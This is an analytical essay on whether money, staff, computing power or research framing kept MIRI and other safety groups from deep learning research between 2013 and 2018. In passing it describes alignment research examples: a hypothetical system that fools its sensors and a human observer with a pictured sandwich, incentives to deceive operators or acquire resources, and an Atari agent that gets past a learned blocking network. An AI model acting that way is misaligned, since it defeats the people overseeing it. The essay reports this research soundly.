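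MIRI's other large gifts are less suitable. The grant that followed the favourable review of logical induction was $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The first $1.25 million arrived in 2017, so some of that year's extra income was a response to MIRI's research. Donors may also respond to need. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it missed a $6 million target, and a donor then offered $2.9 million to make up the difference. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave MIRI another $10 million.

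### What MIRI did with the money

If a lack of money had been the only thing keeping MIRI from deep learning experiments, MIRI should have started them once it could afford to. To check this, we need to know what MIRI was planning before the gifts.

MIRI published *2017 Updates and Strategy* in April 2017, about a month before the first Ethereum gift. It was already planning to explore new research directions, keep the results private at least through late 2017, and hire software engineers to test "AI safety ideas related to machine learning". It was also working on a project with DeepMind. Its staff now thought AGI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035, partly because AlphaGo had shown that existing techniques could go further than they had expected. They also gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would resemble current machine learning systems.

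By the summer of 2017, MIRI had more money than ever and a more favourable forecast for machine learning. If a lack of money or doubt about scaling had been the main obstacle, these changes should have moved it towards deep learning. Instead, it cut back its 2016 machine learning agenda that year.

In November 2018 MIRI described three themes of its new research. One was a search for new foundations for optimization, the process of finding a good solution among many possible ones. MIRI wanted a method that was transparent and easier to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is the usual way of training neural networks, and it reduces errors by repeatedly making small changes to the strengths of the network's connections. Another theme was finding parts of thinking that people could follow step by step, without going back to the hand-written rules of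 early AI. The third was running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet simulated on a computer.

This work was practical in that MIRI's staff wrote software and used it to test their intuitions. But they wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and did not expect it to classify images any time soon. MIRI wrote that it was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". It thought that a general AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made such systems much more robust.

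This is nearly the view that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended in October 2013. By 2018, MIRI was spending about four times as much as in 2014 and was much more willing to experiment, but it still thought a safe system needed a different design. Benya Fallenstein had begun an earlier version of the new work about three years before, well ahead of the gifts.

MIRI's spending followed a similar pattern. It planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and spent almost $1 million more. In its review of the year, MIRI reported that much of the extra money went on recruitment workshops for programmers, about $170,000 on interns and about $300,000 on a new office. Computing equipment was not among the main items. By then MIRI could also pay competitive salaries, and its example of a senior recruit was Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

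The first Ethereum gift would have bought about a thousand pairs of the graphics cards that Krizhevsky used for AlexNet, but it would not have paid for research at the frontier. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, cost $35 million, six times what MIRI raised in 2017. Much of the early safety research on deep learning cost far less, though, and MIRI could have paid for some of it.

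All this counts against the idea that a lack of money was MIRI's only constraint, but it doesn't show that money had no effect. The gifts let MIRI recruit more widely and build software alongside its mathematics, so they probably increased how much research it did. However, they don't seem to have turned that research towards neural networks.

### Was it a fair test?

The cryptocurrency boom explains why some people had money to give, but not why they gave it to MIRI. They may have chosen MIRI because they liked its existing views. If so, each gift brought approval as well as money, and MIRI had a reason to keep those views if it wanted the donors to give again. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced further gifts from two of them: $15.6 million from the investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017, and $4.4 million from Buterin.

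This objection limits what the experiment can show, but the simple resource explanation still doesn't fit. The gifts were for general use, so MIRI could have spent them on deep learning. If fear of disappointing donors stopped it, how donors framed their gifts mattered more than how much they gave.

The gifts also differ from the grants Myers studied because MIRI got them whether or not it changed direction, while scientists could get the grants only by working on the chosen topic. MIRI's response therefore shows what it preferred to do with more money, but not what it would have done if somebody had offered it $1 million only for deep learning research.

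A second objection is that MIRI was short of money when it made its earlier choices. In late 2016 MIRI called itself "still fairly funding-constrained" after a fundraiser raised $589,248 of its $750,000 target. It had said that with $1 million or more it could contract more researchers to work on logical induction and machine learning, so extra money would have paid for at least some machine learning research in 2016. Even in 2018, MIRI called funding "still something of a bottleneck".

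A gift in 2017 also came too late to show what the same gift would have done in 2013, before MIRI had spent years hiring mathematicians. MIRI did receive one earlier windfall, in 2013, when Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment network, gave it about $500,000 in the network's cryptocurrency, XRP, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. The gift was MIRI's largest up to then and made up a third of its donations for the year. MIRI went on to publish a mathematical agenda in 2014.

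This fits the framing explanation, but the test is weak. MIRI did not plan to convert the whole gift into dollars immediately, and its value could have fallen. Farquhar assumes that a researcher at a company costs $300,000 a year. At that rate, the gift would have paid one machine learning specialist for less than two years. MIRI had also announced its move to mathematics in April 2013, so changing direction would have meant abandoning a new plan.

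The most convincing objection is that MIRI had enough money but not enough suitable people. In December 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, preferably with machine learning experience. It offered excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. By the end of 2018 it had added three researchers. Eight workshops for programmers that year had produced one full-time recruit, four interns and about ten people who might join later.

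MIRI raised almost $11 million over 2017 and 2018 and spent just under $6 million. It saved some of the difference deliberately, to keep a year and a half of expenses in reserve. But trouble finding staff would also leave money unspent, and MIRI would have hired faster if money had been its only problem.

The shortage can't explain the kind of work MIRI wanted the new staff to do. It was looking for engineers to help find an alternative to gradient descent. If it had hired all ten, it would probably have made faster progress on that, but there is little reason to think it would have moved to neural networks. Staff shortages may still have mattered at an earlier stage. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the Ethereum gift alongside the departure of two researchers, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, and the arrival of four others. It linked a shift in research priorities to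 these staff changes. Because funding and staff changed at almost the same time, comparing MIRI before and after May 2017 can't separate their effects.

A better test would need MIRI's internal records. Published papers are a poor guide because MIRI kept most of its new results private. Records of how staff divided their time would show whether work on neural networks rose or fell after the gift, and research proposals from before May 2017 would show whether anyone had wanted to do more. Application records would show whether MIRI rejected deep learning researchers or they declined its offers. We would also need the same information about a similar group that had no cryptocurrency donors, to account for AlphaGo and other influences on the whole field.

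The 2021 gift from the Ethereum investor would partly suit such a study because the donor fixed the yearly amounts in advance. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, with the rest available in 2025, so its research in 2022 could not have influenced how much it received in 2023. But the gift came after the turn to deep learning, and the donor had already seen MIRI spend $1 million.

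### The applicants who just missed a grant

The Future of Life Institute's files may contain a larger natural experiment. In 2015 it ran a grant competition for AI safety research, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, and chose 37 projects from almost 300 applications. Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a hopeless one, but they find it much harder to rank proposals near the cutoff. If small differences in scores decided those cases, then funding among these applicants was close to random.

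An analyst could compare what applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff did over the following years. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because it tests for a sudden jump in the outcome at the cutoff. A shortage of money was probably holding such people back if the funded applicants did much more deep learning safety research than the unfunded ones, but probably not if the unfunded applicants did the work anyway.

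The comparison would need the score and rank of every application, including the rejected ones, and a record of any case in which the panel ignored the ranking, for instance to avoid funding too many projects on one subject. The analyst would also have to classify each applicant's papers from several years before and after 2015 and find out who else funded the research. Open Philanthropy began making many more grants in 2016. If it funded some of the rejected applicants, the difference between the two groups would shrink and money would look less important than it was.

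There may also be too few close cases. With 15 applicants on each side of the line, a standard statistical test would be likely to detect only a difference of about 50 percentage points or more, such as 75 percent of winners and 25 percent of losers continuing with deep learning safety research. A smaller real effect could easily go unnoticed.

Winning may have helped researchers in ways besides the money. A grant from a well-publicized competition signalled to universities that AI safety was a respectable subject, and the winners met one another through the competition. These benefits might have changed their research even if the grants had been very small.

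All the applicants had also chosen to propose work on AI safety, so we could learn from the competition how much money mattered to people who already wanted to do such research, but little about people who thought experiments on neural networks were pointless. MIRI won a three-year grant, but the last instalment was only $80,000, about 4 percent of its expected budget for 2017, which is too little for us to learn much about how money affected MIRI.

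### The FTX collapse

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had promised money to many AI safety projects that year. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX did not fail because of anything its grantees were researching, so the timing of the loss was unrelated to their plans.

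An analyst could compare groups that had already received their money with groups that were still waiting. If payment dates depended mostly on paperwork, the two sets should have been similar before the collapse. The analyst would need the fund's full list of commitments, the date and amount of each payment, any replacement funding, and a record of how each group divided its research time before and after the collapse.

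The bankruptcy administrators could try to recover money that groups had already received, so some of these groups may have stopped spending in case they had to pay it back. That would make them look more like the groups that never received anything. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding, so some of those that lost money may have replaced it within months.

Besides changing budgets, the collapse damaged the reputation of effective altruism, the movement to which FTX's founder and many AI safety researchers belonged, and may have made some people less willing to work for the groups involved. Less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought new attention and eventually new funders to AI safety. ChatGPT affected both paid and unpaid groups, so comparing them could partly control for its effect.

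By 2022 most technical AI safety groups already studied deep learning, so the collapse can help show what happens when people who want to run experiments on neural networks lose their funding. If they had to stop, that would be good evidence that money limited research in the 2020s, though not that it did in 2013.

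## Comparing research groups, newcomers and people who moved

MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts changed its income while its beliefs stayed much the same, so the gifts can't show how different beliefs would have affected its research. To learn that, we need to compare groups or people who saw AI differently.

### The ideal comparisons

The ideal test of framing would compare two safety groups in 2013 with the same budget and computers and equally skilled staff. One group would expect to make AI safe by proving theorems, the other by running experiments. If only the second group took up deep learning, framing would explain the difference. The ideal test of resources would compare a rich group and a poor group that were equally keen to run experiments.

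Both tests use what John Stuart Mill in 1843 called the method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or a necessary part of the cause. Mill's method of agreement instead compares several cases with the same outcome and looks for the one thing they have in common.

Mill doubted that the method of difference could work on whole societies. Comparing two nations that differed only in their tariffs would show whether tariffs make a country rich, but he thought no such pair existed, because nations with different trade laws also differ in many other ways. Comparing safety groups raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a group's view of AI affects whom it hires and who funds it.

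Difference-in-differences is less demanding. The groups can start out different, provided they would have changed by the same amount without the event we are studying:

effect = (A's share after − A's share before) − (B's share after − B's share before)

Group A experienced the event, group B is the comparison, and the share is the percentage of each group's work that concerns deep learning. Suppose A appoints a research director who favours experiments. Over the next two years, A's share rises from 10 to 40 percent and B's from 20 to 35 percent. The estimated effect of the appointment is the difference between the two increases, 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points.

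This estimate is wrong if the two groups' shares were already changing at different rates. If A's share had been growing 5 points a year faster than B's before the appointment, we would have expected a 10-point difference anyway, and the director added only 5. The estimate is also wrong if the appointment affected B. If A's director gave talks that persuaded some of B's staff, the director caused part of B's rise, and subtracting that part makes the effect look too small.

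### Five groups, 2014–2018

The most useful groups to compare are MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Farquhar's survey for AI Impacts gives staff numbers for MIRI and the companies at the end of 2016, and an FHI quarterly update (2017) gives its planned spending.

| Group | Framing | Money or staff | Computing power | Early deep learning work |
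|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Understand ideal reasoning first | 7 research fellows and a $1.75 million budget in 2016 | Could afford small experiments | Announced a machine learning agenda in 2016 and cut it back in 2017 |
| FHI | Philosophy, theory and experiments side by side | About £1.3 million for all subjects in 2017 | Enough to train game-playing agents for a day | Human oversight of Atari agents, July 2017 |
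| CHAI | Machines should learn what people want | $5.56 million starting grant in 2016 | A large university's | Learning goals from an Atari game, by 2018 |
| OpenAI safety team | Study the methods that current systems use | 0.5–1.5 full-time researchers in 2016 | A leading AI laboratory's | Learning from human preferences, June 2017 |
| DeepMind safety team | Much the same as OpenAI's | 3–4 full-time researchers in 2016 | A leading AI laboratory's | The same paper, June 2017 |

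At the end of 2016, MIRI had more people doing technical safety research than OpenAI and DeepMind combined. Six months later, the two companies published their joint paper on learning from human preferences. The number of safety researchers therefore doesn't explain who took up deep learning. The company researchers had an advantage over MIRI's fellows because they could turn to colleagues whose job was training large networks.

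### Which pairs are informative?

MIRI and FHI are the best pair for testing framing. They were the two established groups in the field and had similar budgets in 2015. In 2017 MIRI spent $2.1 million, while FHI planned to spend the equivalent of about $1.6 million on a wider range of subjects, including biological weapons and the politics of AI. But FHI's researchers, not MIRI's, published a deep learning experiment.

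In that experiment, reported in *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents to play Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would lead to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. A neural network learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours. The method prevented every catastrophe in two simple cases. In *Road Runner* it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but an agent got past an early version of the blocking network by waiting for its pursuer in the top corner of the screen.

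So a shortage of money can't explain why MIRI did less of this work than FHI. But the two groups differed in more than their framing. FHI held monthly seminars with DeepMind, and the experiment had a co-author at Stanford and a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The experiment was also a small part of FHI's work, and FHI continued its theoretical work alongside it. In early 2017, Stuart Armstrong was still developing ideas about question-answering AI systems and how to interrupt an agent safely, and Eric Drexler was drafting documents on approaches to safety.

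FHI also wrote that it would probably use further donations to add researchers in machine learning, technical safety and AI strategy. We would expect this from a group that wanted to do more deep learning work than it could pay for. MIRI's fundraising plans from 2016 look different because they featured theorists and prizes. By the end of 2018, after Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, FHI seemed to lack suitable people more than money.

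MIRI and CHAI are a second useful pair. Both were in Berkeley, and their budgets for 2019 were about $4.8 million and $3 million. Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, and three colleagues published a mathematical framework in 2016 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* presents its method as a special case of this game, in which the person can only say which of two clips is better.

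This makes it harder to describe the field as divided between mathematics and experiments. The Berkeley framework was as abstract as much of MIRI's work, but it used the standard vocabulary of machine learning, so people could turn it into a program. Pieter Abbeel, one of its four authors, had also co-written a 2016 paper that used deep networks to infer goals from behaviour. CHAI therefore had people with deep learning skills from the start, and because it was new, it had no earlier research against which to measure a change. Comparing CHAI with MIRI gives further evidence that lack of money didn't keep MIRI from deep learning, but it can't show whether framing or lack of skill did.

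We can test the resources explanation by comparing the Oxford experiment with the one at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers had similar aims and used some of the same games, and in both experiments a network learned to stand in for a human judge. The papers appeared only a month apart even though the groups had very different resources, so a group evidently didn't need a company's budget to begin.

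The Oxford group may still have needed the companies. Saunders and colleagues used OpenAI's free software for running Atari games and built on its published code for training agents. Jan Leike of DeepMind commented on their paper, and one of the Oxford researchers, Owain Evans, had read a draft of the companies' paper. The group benefited from OpenAI's resources without paying for them. Comparing the two budgets would miss this help, just as difference-in-differences fails when the event being studied also affects the comparison group.

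The most common comparison, between MIRI and OpenAI or DeepMind, is the least informative, because these organizations differed in framing, staff, computing power, salaries and age all at once. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, by contrast, were too similar for a useful comparison, and wrote their main early paper together.

The method of agreement narrows the possible explanations a little. The four groups that published deep learning safety work by 2018 were two companies, a university centre and a philosophical institute, so they didn't share a type of employer or a level of funding. All four had people who thought experiments on current systems were worthwhile, and all had regular contact with people who could run them. MIRI had some contact too, including a project with DeepMind in 2017, so contact was probably not enough by itself. But no group in the table combined machine learning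 skills with a theory-first framing, or the reverse, for long enough for us to tell whether skills or framing mattered more.

### Two fields outside the AI safety community

Researchers with no particular interest in catastrophic risk were studying the failures of neural networks by 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture with a change people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and found one for every picture they tried by searching for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong answer. Many also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data.

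"Intriguing properties of neural networks" appeared in December 2013, about two months after Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued with their critics about whether to build safety in from the start. It shows that the technology of the time allowed relevant experiments. It is weaker evidence about what held MIRI back, because Szegedy and his co-authors, who worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, had better equipment and more experience with neural networks than MIRI. They also weren't looking for a theory of safe superintelligence.

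Fairness researchers, who study whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others, offer a contrast because many of them had modest resources. Much of their early work concerned simple statistical scores, such as those US courts use to predict reoffending. Once companies were selling face-analysis software based on deep learning, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products in 2018 with about 1,300 photographs, without having to train a network themselves.

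These researchers took up deep learning when it began to affect the people they were concerned about. The AI safety community worried about machines that didn't exist yet, so no product launch could prompt it to make the same change.

### How much computing power did the experiments need?

If a lack of computing power kept safety groups away from deep learning, the useful experiments must have needed more computing power than those groups could afford. We can check this by looking at how much researchers used.

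| Work | Scale | Within a small charity's means? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Two graphics cards for five to six days | Yes |
| Adversarial examples for handwritten digits, 2013 | Networks with as few as two layers of 100 units | Yes |
| Adversarial examples for the largest network tested, 2013 | About 1 billion adjustable connections | Only with help from its makers |
| Learning Atari games from human preferences, 2017 | One graphics processor for about a day | Yes |
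| GPT-3, 2020 | 10,000 graphics processors | No |

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain that they split AlexNet between two graphics cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network. The hard part was writing software fast enough to make this practical. They then published their code, which made it easier for anyone who knew how to use it to do the same.

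An ordinary computer could train one of the smallest networks in the adversarial-example experiments, which had two layers of 100 units and about 90,000 adjustable connections, compared with 60 million in AlexNet. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a simpler and faster way to produce the misleading pictures. A safety group with one competent programmer could have worked on this problem in 2014, although it would have needed outside help to check whether the result held for the billion-connection network.

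The preference experiments of 2017 were also cheap, although they came from two of the world's richest AI laboratories. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* puts the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25, less than the cost of the human judgements. Researchers have to repeat experiments many times before they work, but even 200 runs would have cost $5,000 in computing, the price of one MIRI workshop in 2013.

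People's time also limited the Oxford experiment more than computing power did. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch an agent for at least a year to apply their method to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a harder Atari game; more graphics processors wouldn't have shortened that time.

A shortage of computing power therefore can't explain why a group did no deep learning experiments at all between 2013 and 2017, though a shortage of skill might. Some of these experiments also weren't possible at the start. Nobody at MIRI in 2012 could have planned to buy equipment for studying adversarial examples, because nobody knew that such examples existed.

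Computing power mattered much more once researchers wanted to study language models. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes this change in *What just happened?* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with people, and argued that larger models would help safety research. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, recalled that the team struggled to get its models to follow instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". No charity could have afforded the computing power to do the same. Safety researchers could do entry-level experiments on their own computers, but for frontier experiments they had to join a company or persuade one to share its models.

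### New people or changed minds?

Newcomers could account for much of the turn. Suppose that 20 safety researchers spend 10 percent of their time on deep learning. A few years later the same 20 people spend 20 percent, and 60 newcomers have arrived who spend 80 percent. The average is now

(20 × 20 + 60 × 80) / 80 = 65 percent.

The share of the field's time spent on deep learning has risen 55 points, from 10 to 65 percent. Without the newcomers, it would have risen by only 10. The other 45 points come from entry, because newcomers now make up three quarters of the field and spend 60 points more of their time on deep learning than the original researchers do. Ten points is a generous figure for conversion. If we weight the change among the original researchers by their quarter of the final field, it contributes only 2.5 points.

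When people leave a group, the change in its average can also be mistaken for a change of mind. If ten of the original 20 do only theory and the other ten spend 20 percent of their time on deep learning, the average is 10 percent. If the ten theorists leave, the average rises to 20 percent, although everyone who remains is doing what they did before.

If established safety researchers turned to deep learning while their budgets and colleagues stayed the same, a change of framing is the likely reason. Newcomers' motives are harder to infer. A machine learning researcher might have joined the field because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made it look respectable, or because paid jobs had become available.

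The AI safety field grew quickly enough that newcomers could account for most of its shift to deep learning. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organizations with AI safety programmes in 2016, compared with little more than MIRI and FHI two years earlier. Many of the newcomers were academics with Future of Life Institute grants. However, some researchers also moved from the non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, and counting organizations doesn't separate them from people who were new to the subject.

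To measure conversion properly, we would need a list of everyone who worked on AI safety in, say, 2014, including those who later left. We could then classify each person's research every year until 2020 and record each change of employer. Because the field was so small then, one careful researcher could probably do this in a few months.

### Paul Christiano's path

Christiano is the clearest example of an established safety researcher who turned to deep learning. According to Ngo, he was active on the rationality forum LessWrong from 2010, was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and wrote several papers on agent foundations. He was also studying for a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what programs can learn from data, and completed it in 2017, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

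In October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Paul Christiano was lead author on a deep learning paper about transferring skills from a simulated robot to a real one, with several co-authors from OpenAI. In November he argued that alignment research should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which people would build by extending existing methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. By June 2017 he was at OpenAI and first author on the paper about human preferences.

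He argued for working on prosaic alignment because he thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10 percent, that deep learning would lead to AGI. He thought work on a concrete kind of system would probably be useful even if the eventual design was different. If AGI arrived soon, it was more likely to be prosaic, and there would be less time to prepare. He also thought people could start straight away, because the missing ideas didn't depend on the details of future networks.

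MIRI's researchers agreed with Christiano about much of the danger, including that a highly capable agent could have worthless goals and would tend to seek power. They disagreed with him about whether anyone could align a system produced by a training process nobody fully understood. Christiano thought it unreasonable to be confident that this was impossible. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports his view that many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. If he is right, it makes sense to search hard for a solution, since even a failure may reveal why there isn't one.

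Paul Christiano published the case for prosaic alignment before he had a full-time job at OpenAI, so that job can't have been the origin of the idea. But OpenAI had existed for almost a year by then, he had already worked with its staff, and he may have known that he could go there. He had also been advising Open Philanthropy, which preferred research close to machine learning. The dates support the view that his framing of the problem changed before his resources did, but they don't rule out some influence from the people and opportunities around him. Notes or drafts from 2013 to 2015 would be better evidence, because people often hold a view for years before they publish it.

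His own argument also shows that a lack of experiments doesn't prove a theory-first framing. In 2016 he thought that none of the promising approaches to alignment was ready to turn into code, and that researchers would need "some good ideas" before they knew which experiments to run. Someone could therefore expect deep learning to lead to AGI and still spend most of their time on theory.

Christiano acted on that view in 2021, when he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. He wrote in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, that he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. If access to large computers made people prefer experiments, we wouldn't expect a researcher who had that access to give it up for theory. But he may have been unusual, and people who leave a company seldom give all their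 reasons in public.

Ngo thinks that joining OpenAI was a strategic mistake. In his account, Christiano's predictions about AI turned out well, and people took this as support for OpenAI's whole strategy, including parts that Christiano opposed internally. Ngo also objects that Christiano treated prosaic alignment as an alternative to understanding intelligence, when such an understanding might have helped researchers align neural networks. Ngo is a critic writing ten years later, but *What just happened?* also credits Christiano's essays with providing the main intellectual arguments for the community's new outlook. If that is right, counting converts would understate the effect of Christiano's conversion, because a student who read the essays in 2017 and joined the field would count as a newcomer, even though the cause was an established researcher's change of mind.

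### Why people who move are a poor sample

A researcher who moves from a non-profit to a company has the same education and much the same beliefs as before, but gets both better computers and different colleagues, so the move doesn't isolate the effect of resources.

But researchers who move may differ from those who stay, because companies choose whom to hire and researchers choose where to apply. Suppose ten theorists join AI companies and the deep learning share of their work rises from 10 to 80 percent, while the share for those who stay rises from 10 to 20 percent. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 70 − 10 = 60 points. If the companies hired those ten because they had already started retraining, they might have reached 50 percent without moving, in which case the new jobs added only 30 points.

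Some researchers who moved were already interested in this work before they joined a better laboratory, though the move may have let them do more. William Saunders, who ran the Oxford experiment in 2017, was doing deep learning research well before he had OpenAI's computers. He later worked at OpenAI on WebGPT, a language model that could search the web. Tom Everitt studied faulty reward signals at the Australian National University and collaborated with DeepMind before he joined it.

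If the researchers most interested in deep learning move from non-profits to companies, the non-profits become more theoretical on average and the companies' safety teams grow, even if nobody changes their mind. Jessica Taylor, who had practical experience of machine learning, left MIRI in 2017, so any comparison of MIRI with OpenAI after that partly reflects who had left.

A fairer comparison would include people who turned down a company's job offer, since the company had judged them suitable too. Studying people who moved for reasons unrelated to their research, such as a visa problem or a partner's job, would be better still. Oxford's closure of FHI in 2024 forced a whole group of researchers to move at once, but the field had turned to deep learning long before then.

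## Reasons given at the time for MIRI's stalled machine learning agenda

Jessica Taylor, who led the machine learning agenda that MIRI announced in 2016, wrote in 2017 about why it had made so little progress and why she was no longer working on it. Her account is more direct evidence of what researchers were thinking than a comparison of groups, which shows only who took up deep learning.

### Traces in the documents

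Political scientists call this kind of inquiry process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as a way to test explanations within a single case by looking for evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses. The first step is to write down what evidence we should expect to find if each explanation were true. It helps to do this before reading the documents, because a determined reader can later fit almost any document to a favourite explanation.

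| Where to look | If framing stalled the agenda | If a shortage of money, staff or computing power stalled it |
|---|---|---|
| The original plan | Theorems and guarantees | Experiments, with their costs |
| Job advertisements | Mathematicians wanted | Machine learning posts that stay empty |
| How staff spent their time | On other theoretical work | On the agenda, until something ran out |
| Reasons for stopping | No clear standard of success; little interest in experiments | A cancelled post, a refused grant, too few machines |

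Stephen Van Evera's *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (1997) sorts traces by how sure we are to find them if the explanation is true, and by whether anything else could have produced them. A hoop test looks for a trace that must exist if the explanation is true. If the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, he is innocent, but his presence proves little. A smoking-gun test looks for a trace that would be very hard to explain otherwise, such as a gun still smoking in the suspect's hand. Finding it almost settles the matter, but failing to find it hardly helps the suspect. A few tests, such as checking film from a bank's security camera, are decisive whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Most tests, which Van Evera calls straws in the wind, are not decisive either way.

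MIRI's announcements and Taylor's account contain no decisive evidence, such as a memo cancelling an experiment for lack of money or rejecting an affordable one as uninformative, so choosing between the ideas and resources explanations depends on weaker evidence.

### Eight problems and a sandwich

Around March 2016, Taylor came to think that AI safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning systems. At about the same time, some other researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. Taylor talked to Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others and then drew up a list of problems, and MIRI (2016) announced the project on 4 May. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, were to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. Taylor gave the progress of deep learning as the reason. Fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks seemed powerful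 and general, so she wanted to know what would follow if similar methods led to AGI.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, July 2016) sets out eight problems. Three concern systems that rely heavily on people: how a system can notice that its training examples leave a question open, imitate a person reliably, and help an overseer judge its actions. The other five concern systems that act more independently: how to make such a system pursue goals about the world rather than its own sensor readings, learn concepts that exclude strange borderline cases, limit its side effects, avoid pursuing its goals too hard, and have no incentive to deceive its operators or acquire resources.

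To explain the problem of goals about the world, Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that should make sure somebody gets lunch. Its designers put various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. The system can then succeed by putting a sandwich in the room. It can do just as well by putting a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, placing a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking a human observer. The training examples don't distinguish these two strategies. Better sensors would help only until the system learned to fool those too.

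Taylor and colleagues sketch a possible solution. The system summarizes each state of the world, S, as a short list of numbers, φ(S). The designers show it a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, and it scores other states by how close they are to G:

U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G)).

The result depends on which numbers φ assigns to the picture and the sandwich. If the system picks numbers that help it predict what it will observe later, it should give the two different numbers, because moving the camera would reveal that the picture is on paper. But a more capable system might plug its sensors into a virtual world it has made, where every future observation matches a room with a real sandwich, and predicting observations would then no longer require distinguishing the two.

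Taylor and colleagues suggested letting φ change only slowly. Just before it enters the virtual world, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so its numbers should be far from those for a real one. Suppose they are 10 units away and φ can move at most 1 unit per step. One step later, inside the virtual world, the numbers are still at least 9 units away, so the system scores badly for deceiving itself. But in this example, nine more steps could close the gap. They presented the idea as worth exploring, and wrote that somebody still had to state it precisely and study it in theory and experiment.

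### A new subject, but much the same method

The agenda was mainly theoretical. In its May announcement, MIRI described much of the work as improving its "high-level theoretical understanding" of AI that carries out limited tasks. In an August strategy update, MIRI (2016) gave the goal as "formal models and theoretical tools". Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and admitted that these might seem extreme in ordinary machine learning. They also acknowledged that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was more concrete than their paper.

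In a public Q&A in October 2016, Taylor said that MIRI mostly studied how one could build a system to do something in principle, for instance with unlimited computing power or access to extremely powerful machine learning. That work requires few graphics cards, so a shortage of computing power could hardly have slowed it.

The agenda left some room for experiments. Taylor and colleagues suggested building environments like Atari games, with glitches for a system to exploit, and testing existing anomaly-detection methods to see where they failed. But that summer MIRI was advertising for a type theorist, a specialist in a branch of logic used in proofs and programming languages, and for research fellows with strong mathematical intuitions. Two new researchers were to work mostly on agent foundations, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, said in October that he hoped the next couple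 of hires after them would work on machine learning.

MIRI's researchers came to take the possibility of AGI from deep learning more seriously, but what they counted as progress was still largely mathematical. MIRI's research topics suggest that its turn came in 2016, but someone looking for experiments on deep networks would not choose that year. Formal publication dates would be even more misleading, because Taylor's *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems* (2020) is the same agenda paper, published as a chapter in a book on the ethics of AI.

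### Why Taylor stopped

Taylor and Ryan Carey, a data scientist who joined the project, developed concrete ideas about only one of the eight problems, how a system can detect that its training examples are ambiguous. A well-known story illustrates this problem. A US army network seemed to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it had learned to recognize the weather, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one.

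With one existing method, the program would keep every rule that fits the pictures so far and answer only when all the rules agree. It would ask a person about a picture of an American tank in sunshine. The method can guarantee a limit on the number of questions, but efficient versions exist only for simple sets of rules, and the guarantee fails if none of the rules is right. Looking back in 2017, Taylor thought her own approach to the problem was a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident.

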